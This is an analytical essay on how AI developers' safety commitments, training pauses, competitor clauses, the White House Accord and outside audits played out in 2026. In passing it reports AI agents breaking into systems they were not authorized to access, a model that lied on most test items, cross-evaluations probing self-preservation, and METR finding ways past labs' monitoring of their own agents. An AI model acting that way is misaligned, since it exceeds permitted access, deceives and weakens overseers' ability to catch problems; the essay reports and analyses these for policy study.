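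The summer investigation offers a rough baseline for what OpenAI might have done without the pledge. Three people spent six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days from just one of the four assessors. That increase is a real contribution of staff time and disclosure, even though the access is narrower than promised.

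Amodei's promise almost certainly prompted Altman to promise employee-like access, because Altman did so in response and on the same day. The smaller programme that followed is much closer to what the breach and the Accord might have produced by themselves. Anthropic's example probably made the programme larger or brought it forward, and it gave critics a promise to measure OpenAI against.

### Pauses, delays and the releases around them

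Working with evaluators requires a developer to share some secrets and use some staff time, but a developer that pauses training can lose its place in the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted pauses in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, and other work in which they used tools, in late September after further incidents with its agents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests. It is unclear when the September pause ended, though OpenAI's plan in November for METR to examine its largest reinforcement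 learning run suggests that training had resumed or soon would.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later made a larger sacrifice by delaying its next generation of models. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, is now due to start in January instead of November, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic is using the extra time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

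| Period in 2026 | What a developer gave up | Releases and announcements around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of some training, and its largest planned run on hold until the 28th | OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September |
| From late September | OpenAI: other training of its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
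| November to January | Anthropic: at least six weeks before pretraining its next models | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November; Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's progress on 29 November |

The last column is a reason for caution about the other two. OpenAI began selling its strongest model six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released two models during the month it was delaying the next one. Rivals did not stop either. A pause in training delays products that customers will see months later, so a company can easily announce one while sales continue. Withholding a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, costs more in the short run because customers are ready to pay for it.

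OpenAI's pauses were a sacrifice, but its rivals don't seem to have caused them. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, and the September one followed incidents with OpenAI's own agents. A company whose agents repeatedly break into systems they aren't authorized to access has strong reasons of its own to stop and fix them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

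Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no accident forced it. Amodei says the decision was proactive and that six weeks is very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. The company had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June.

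In Gan's model, a developer that cared only about its own profits would delay only if each month of delay cut the probability of catastrophe by at least about 8.3 percentage points, or roughly 11 points for six weeks. Anthropic may believe its delay reduces the risk by that much, or it may care about more than profit. More likely, the delay costs Anthropic less than a delay in the model would, because its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports.

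The delay came with other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, which has delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. A company can announce a delay without losing much, but moving researchers to safety work leaves fewer people to improve its next product.

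Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that the original date and the new one appear only in Anthropic's own documents, and that only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. But the company also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something.

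The date of the prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay before protesters gathered at its headquarters and before a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic wasn't a safe laboratory. Those events can't have caused the delay, although earlier criticism might have. Anthropic may also have wanted to look responsible before selling shares, but that seems less likely because it listed the delay among the risks to investors.

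Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, when newspapers reported the delay, but the rise is very weak evidence of what the six-week delay cost the company. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and a company that compiles stock indexes was adding Anthropic to them that same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes carry a burden alone, because it was probably costly and nobody with power over the company seems to have demanded it. It would be evidence that leading by example works only if a rival slowed down in response, and no clear case of that had appeared by early December. Amodei asks Congress to impose a longer waiting period on everyone, which suggests that he doesn't expect his rivals to follow voluntarily.

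### The White House Accord

Unlike Anthropic, the White House could have threatened the companies with a law, but on 29 September it asked for very little. The National Law Review describes a one-page document that creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance. The document doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or specify whether anyone must publish the audit results.

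The Accord also set no dates. CNA (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, to agree on dates.

| Layer | What each company undertakes | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | A process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
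| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To bring in an outsider who tests whether the controls and monitoring work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | The company "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since a company can be asked whether it has an external auditor on 31 December. The wording is softest for the board committee, which matters most if safety and sales conflict, because its members could tell a chief executive to delay a profitable model. The Accord doesn't specify what they must do when an auditor finds a serious fault.

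The Accord lacks two parts of a complete demand on partners, a threat and an assurance. It states duties but sets no amount of money, staff or testing time by which to compare the companies. It contains no threat beyond the remark that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic would welcome such a law, so for that company the remark is closer to a promise. No company has an assurance that its rivals won't choose more lenient auditors.

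The companies had their own reasons to sign. Nvidia's and Meta's chief executives had opposed a joint public-private regulator, and a voluntary agreement without penalties is a less burdensome alternative. OpenAI needed to reassure people after the summer's breaches. Anthropic had already promised more on evaluators than the Accord asks for, and Amodei says the Accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The White House may have followed Anthropic on evaluators as much as it led the other five companies.

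Signing therefore shows little more than agreement. By early December, the Accord may have led to at most part of OpenAI's assessment programme, and the breach and Anthropic's pledge explain that part at least as well.

The four companies to watch are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed for xAI. If they have all hired outside auditors by 31 December, the White House will probably deserve some credit, because they had less reason than OpenAI to do so by then. The Seoul commitments suggest that a deadline can get companies to act even without a penalty. But several Seoul signatories met their deadline by publishing documents that anyone could read and criticise, while the Accord lets a company keep its auditor's report private. Hiring an auditor also costs very little relative to these companies' revenue. Acting on an audit would cost more if, for example, an auditor found a serious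 fault at Meta in January and Meta held back a model until its engineers had fixed it.

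## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on what other developers did. Few companies will promise to act alone like that, and the written policies of several leading developers allow them to reconsider if rivals are less careful.

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to act if, or only as long as, others do the same. The first form suits a company that would accept a delay but fears being the only one to delay. The second lets a company drop a promised safeguard once a rival is careless. A *competitor clause* is a passage in a company's safety policy that lets the company change a safeguard because of what rivals do. It usually takes the second form.

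### How matching can lower everyone's safeguards

Suppose three firms each test new models for twelve weeks before release, and each firm's policy lets it match its least careful rival.

| Event | A's testing | B's testing | C's testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep their promise | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| C is short of money and cuts its testing | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| A and B use their competitor clauses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
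| C has lost its head start and cuts again | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| A and B match C again | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only C broke a promise, yet all three firms now test for less than half as long as they did at the start. Testing can also decline without a firm like C. If the firms can't see each other's testing and each believes its rivals test for a week less than they really do, matching their rivals will take them all to eleven weeks, then ten, and so on.

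A stricter clause could require A and B to test for a week longer than their least careful rival. They would then cut their testing to nine weeks instead of eight, and C would keep a small head start and have less reason to cut again. The extra week would also offset a one-week error about how long rivals test, but not a larger one. A fixed minimum of six weeks would stop the decline at six, whatever anyone believed about their rivals.

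Matching could deter C from cutting its testing if A and B could see the cut immediately and respond the same day, because C would gain no head start. But that would require testing to be far more visible than it is now.

### What the companies' policies allow

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one of the most explicit competitor clauses. If another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is the stricter kind of clause, though it has no fixed minimum, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met the conditions.

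| Company and version of its policy | How rivals can affect its safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It commits to its stricter recommendations for the industry only where it is confident that other relevant developers follow them too | It plans to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, or stronger ones, whatever others do |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It can lower a safeguard if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without a comparable one | A public announcement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
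| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No minimum attached to that passage |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its thresholds ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally capable rival model could make Meta's count as less dangerous | A halt to development if Meta can't reduce the most serious risks |
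| xAI, August 2025 | Rivals play no part in its honesty rule, which forbids releasing a model that lies more than half the time on a particular test | xAI decides which models the rule covers |

The companies can revise these texts whenever they like. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so its clause may change or may already have changed.

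xAI's rule shows that a company doesn't need a competitor clause to get around a safeguard. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model with a lying rate of 71.9 percent one week after it published the rule. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cyber attacks. Critics thought that the classification required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, while OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous. A firm that judges its own compliance can often find room in the definitions.

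Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with EU law. The code lets a signatory do less assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are acceptable. In principle the reference could be a rival's model, but the signatory would need to know a great deal about how that model works, and competitors rarely do. The provision does not let a signatory accept more risk because a rival has released an unsafe model.

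### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

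Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other companies do and a list of what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
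| A model helps expert teams to make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| An AI system with access to sensitive work could sabotage it | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
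| AI automates or greatly accelerates important research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, and outside review | A strong argument that even a leading state's team or a malicious insider couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column lists mostly activities, while the right-hand column lists results. Anthropic expects to achieve the recommended results for the first and third dangers but doesn't guarantee it. For the last danger, it writes that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself. It also publishes goals in a separate roadmap and promises to grade its own progress toward them, but it says they are not hard commitments.

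Under the old policy, the default was for Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, unless a reckless rival made stopping pointless. Under the new one, Anthropic can carry on unless it is confident that others will show restraint too. It has a set of "I will if you will" commitments for when it has that confidence. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

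Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped development while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

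That argument works only if the effect is fairly large. In the earlier example of three developers that each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk falls from about 6 percent to about 4 percent if one of them stops. For the pause to make the world more dangerous, the other two would have to become careless enough to exceed 3 percent each, which means the careful developer's presence had been reducing their risk by at least a third. It might do that through its research, its example or its influence on laws, but Anthropic doesn't offer a measurement of the effect.

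Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

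Gallagher accepts that the pressure is real but argues that the old policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, and that the remedy is to impose substantive standards on every developer. Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for enormous training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher also objects that Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's AI safety law, which left the scaling policy without legal force.

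*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that in October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among the actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

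Amodei's list shows that a company can hold back without promising to. But rivals can't plan around restraint they learn about only afterwards. Under the old policy, a cautious rival had some reason to expect Anthropic to stop at a known point, and could have relied on that when making its own promise. If every developer instead waits until it is confident that the others will stop too, none would stop even if all of them were willing to.

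The known thresholds have also changed. Version 3.0 set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, replaced this with a threshold that is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly because of automated research. The new definition is more precise, which should make it easier to dispute a claim that no model has reached it. But a company that can redefine a threshold can change its obligations even if no rival has been careless.

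### Waiting until enough developers join

A minimum participation rule is one way to keep developers from waiting for each other to commit first. Each developer signs a promise that takes effect only when enough others have signed, so none is bound alone.

In the earlier example of six developers, a month's delay by one developer cost it $100 million and saved each of the six $30 million. If *k* developers delay, each of them gains a net 30*k* − 100 million dollars. That is a loss of $10 million when three delay and a gain of $20 million when four do, so a promise to delay only if others do should require at least four developers to take part.

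| Minimum number of developers | Gain for each developer that delays | Gain for each one that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 million | $120 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $150 million |
| 6 | $80 million | Nobody is outside |

With a minimum of four, the coalition will probably end up with exactly four members. If all six joined, any one of them could leave and still get $150 million of protection from the other five, compared with the $80 million it gets by staying. Members would also gain by leaving a coalition of five. Once four remain, another departure would end the agreement, and each member prefers its $20 million to nothing. A minimum of six removes the temptation to leave because any departure would end the agreement.

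Competition raises the number of members needed. Suppose each developer that stays out also takes $15 million of sales from each one that delays. With four members and two outsiders, each member loses $30 million in sales and ends up $10 million worse off overall. With five members and one outsider, each member still gains $35 million overall, so the minimum must be at least five.

However, a high minimum for participation lets one reluctant developer block everyone. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the treaty couldn't reach the emissions figure without Russia, which didn't ratify until late 2004.

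Kyoto's second condition is still useful for AI because a count of companies could be misleading. Ten small developers could satisfy a minimum of ten while every frontier developer stayed outside. A rule based on the share of computing power used to train frontier models would avoid this but would give the largest companies the power that Russia had.

### Coordinated pausing

Under a competitor clause, a rival's dangerous model can be a reason to lower safeguards. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that it should be a reason for everyone to stop. Their scheme has five steps:

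1. Developers, or an outside auditor, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

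During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare because they are so intrusive. They leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger one, and how much two models must have in common to count as similar. A company asked to stop selling its main product because of a rival's test would dispute that the two models are similar.

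| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | A single developer that doesn't take part could still cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, with penalties in a contract | The developers together | A company can decide to pay the penalty and continue |
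| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests all members' models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one organisation with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Governments have to pass a law first |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it would be more consistent than several auditors and more realistic than a new law. If members could choose different auditors, a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. Competition law is an obstacle to some versions of the scheme, particularly a direct agreement between rivals.

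They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous abilities. That is encouraging for the second step of the scheme but is little evidence about the third, in which a company stops because of another company's model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's rivals had no duty to pause. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is in some ways close to a mutual auditor. But neither company has announced an arrangement under which a failed test at one would pause work at the other.

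### OpenAI's argument for shared standards

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition drives progress and keeps any one party from gaining too much power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they also want people to stay in control, and they see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it gets ahead of people.

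Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two principles of Altman and Brockman's proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. Altman and Brockman use their own company as the example, writing that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

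This is the six-developer problem again, and a standard that binds everyone at once would reduce what a cautious company loses to its rivals. It would also address mistaken beliefs about what rivals do, if someone could check what they do. OpenAI also has a stake in whether such a standard is adopted, because a limit on every developer could protect a company already near that limit from faster challengers.

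To measure progress, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A common score would give the companies a single number to compare, which NATO has and they lack. But it would need careful rules, because the result depends on the text used and on how each model divides it into pieces. Later training can also make a model better at tasks such as programming while doing little to improve its text prediction, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous.

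Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't propose a number. Constantin notes that they also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Without those details, another developer can agree with the post and change nothing. In June, OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, and that organisation might eventually check compliance. Amodei set out principles for legislation instead, in the same month as Altman and Brockman's post.

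### Developers outside the coalition

A shared standard binds only the developers that accept it. A common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese laboratories would continue at the same speed and take the lead. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an estimate that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow American developers so closely.

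The article compares this to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. A laboratory a few months behind can train on the leader's outputs (*distillation*), copy techniques that someone else has paid to test, buy training data after the price has fallen, or benefit from stolen secrets. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and slows down too.

The estimate combines two calculations. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared release dates and found that Chinese models trailed by about seven months on average. IFP, a think tank, calculated that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past experience should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that distillation closes about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, which is close to the gap Epoch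 observed. Adding the 6.5 months from distillation to Epoch's seven gives the estimate of 13.5 months.

That agreement makes the figures more believable, but evidence on distillation is scarce and other estimates vary widely. The article's author also suspects that both gaps are larger. American companies often keep their best models private for months, which might add two months to the current lead, and distillation is only one of the ways Chinese laboratories follow. With both adjustments, the gap would be about nine months now and more than fifteen if Chinese laboratories did not follow closely.

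A slowdown's effect on these gaps depends on its form. If American companies kept developing models but released them six months later, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might stay the same or widen. A spy could avoid that wait by stealing an unreleased model. Later releases would give the companies more time to test models before customers could misuse them, but wouldn't slow how quickly the models improve inside the companies.

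Limits on computing power would shrink American companies' lead, though perhaps by less than people expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it provides a 13-month lead, each doubling provides a little over three months. Halving American computing power would then reduce the lead from computing power alone from 13 months to just under ten. This rough calculation assumes that the past relationship continues and that Chinese laboratories don't acquire more chips in the meantime.

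American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which complicates the argument for slowing down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such defences last, Chinese laboratories will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also do less to slow them, because they will be relying on their own work. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will be enough. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and customers who use Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes.

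Programming is also where Chinese laboratories appear to be closest to the Americans and to have copied the most. Programming ability may matter more for safety than other abilities, since AI systems that program well can help build their successors or break into computers. An average lead of six or seven months could therefore overstate the American lead in programming, where a coalition most needs time.

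The author concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. The estimate supports this for laboratories that follow the leaders, but not for a developer already level with them. Google has much less to copy from Anthropic than a Chinese laboratory does, so it could probably keep most of its speed if it stayed outside a coalition that slowed down.

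## How companies and outsiders find out who is falling short

A company can match a careless rival, or pause because a rival's model failed a test, only if it knows what the rival did. Suppose a developer promised to test a new model for twelve weeks and tested it for eight. To show that it broke its promise, an outsider needs the text of the promise and evidence that testing lasted only eight weeks. If the developer never promised anything, the outsider needs a standard for a fair share instead. That could be the average testing time for equally capable models, but then the outsider also has to find out how long other companies tested.

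AI companies publish their promises, often in vague terms, but keep most of what they do private. Critics therefore tend to measure what they can see.

### What spending, staff numbers and policies leave out

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. These figures don't show how much safer any model will be. One company may spend more than another because it pays its engineers more or because its models have more faults to fix.

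Safety staff numbers depend on who counts as a safety researcher, so a company could improve its figure by changing some job titles. Tom's Guide cites a documentary's estimate that more than 20,000 people are working on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. But Anthropic alone has been moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security. Either the estimate is out of date or it covers a much narrower kind of work.

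Published policies are easier to compare because anyone can read them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what twelve companies' policies had in common in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for revising the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
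| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies on METR's list explained how they might revise their policies, but only eight gave conditions for halting development, which would be a far heavier burden. The list also helps identify companies that published nothing. METR counted twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments, so at least eight of them had no policy on the list ten months after the deadline.

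The table doesn't show how strict a condition is or whether a company follows it. xAI is among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, yet it released the coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. The table is also out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR examined.

A better measure would be based on results, such as how often a skilled attacker gets past a company's safeguards, or how long the company takes to notice that an AI agent has left its permitted task. But outsiders can't get most of this information from public documents.

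### Public scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company restricts model weights to staff who need access. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

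| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| The ten other companies | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent. The second group of companies to sign had only two months less to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues think the commitments fit the first group's business better. Several companies in the second group, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly don't build frontier models. Their low scores could mean that they neglected their commitments or that the commitments were written for a different kind of company.

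A small part of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring itself. Companies get a point on one of the 30 indicators if they belong to a body that shares information about risks, and most of the seven companies that got the point qualified through their Forum membership.

Security of model weights was the weakest item, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure fits the companies' scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two met one each, which makes an average of 16.7 percent.

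A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its models. The company may still protect them, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and describing its defences could help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got most of their points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. All 16 companies published their models' abilities, but they also had a commercial reason to do so.

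These scores describe 2024. The newest large comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six areas after reading the evidence on it, including its survey answers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, averages the experts' grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

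According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of about 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for having a convincing plan to prevent an existential catastrophe was a D+.

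The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. A score that counted only published policies could have failed to reflect this weakening, because several of these companies had published longer policies in the same period.

Universities and nonprofits pay for the research behind public scoring, so a company needs to contribute little beyond the staff time it spends answering questions. It can also decline to answer. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies took part in the institute's survey for the first time in late 2025.

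The index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with many outside testers. Five weeks later, agents in one of OpenAI's own security tests attacked Hugging Face. This doesn't make the grade wrong, because a company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong. But the grade would have misled a customer who took it as a forecast.

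### Tests by a rival

Rival developers have the expertise to test each other's models and a reason to look hard for faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in what OpenAI called a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. They checked whether the models flattered users, helped people do harm, tried to preserve themselves or had abilities that could undermine safety tests.

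FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*, a second-hand summary, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini matched or outperformed Anthropic's models in the cross-evaluation, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved in more worrying ways. If the summary is right, a single grade for OpenAI would have hidden a large difference between its models.

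When two companies test each other's models, each pays for its own staff and computing time, so the tests are fairly cheap. But a company that sees only the answers from its rival's model can't tell how long the rival spent on testing, how well it protects the model's weights, or what more powerful model it is using internally. Both companies also have an interest in going easy on each other, since a harsh report could provoke one in return. Nobody learns anything from these tests about a company that doesn't take part.

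### Outside audits

An outside auditor can check a company's work or repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Confirmatory assessments cost less, but an auditor who does only those may miss a danger the developer never tested for.

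It used to be rare for developers to give outside evaluators access to a model before release. When Google's Gemini 1.5 was new, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent public case. Google DeepMind had shared a model with the British government's AI institute, but only a version with safety training, and it didn't let the evaluators retrain the model to see what it could do without that training.

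Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Because one organisation examined all four companies over the same month, this pilot is probably the closest thing the industry has to a common measure.

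METR has also disagreed with a company that cooperates with it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support it. Among other complaints, METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used their models had little value as evidence of overall risk, because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it. Someone who only counted published risk reports would have missed these problems.

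METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Auditing a company's monitoring systems may be even more useful than auditing its reports, because it shows how well the company could detect a problem, which no published policy can show. In early 2026, METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. It did the same at OpenAI later that year with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and again found weaknesses.

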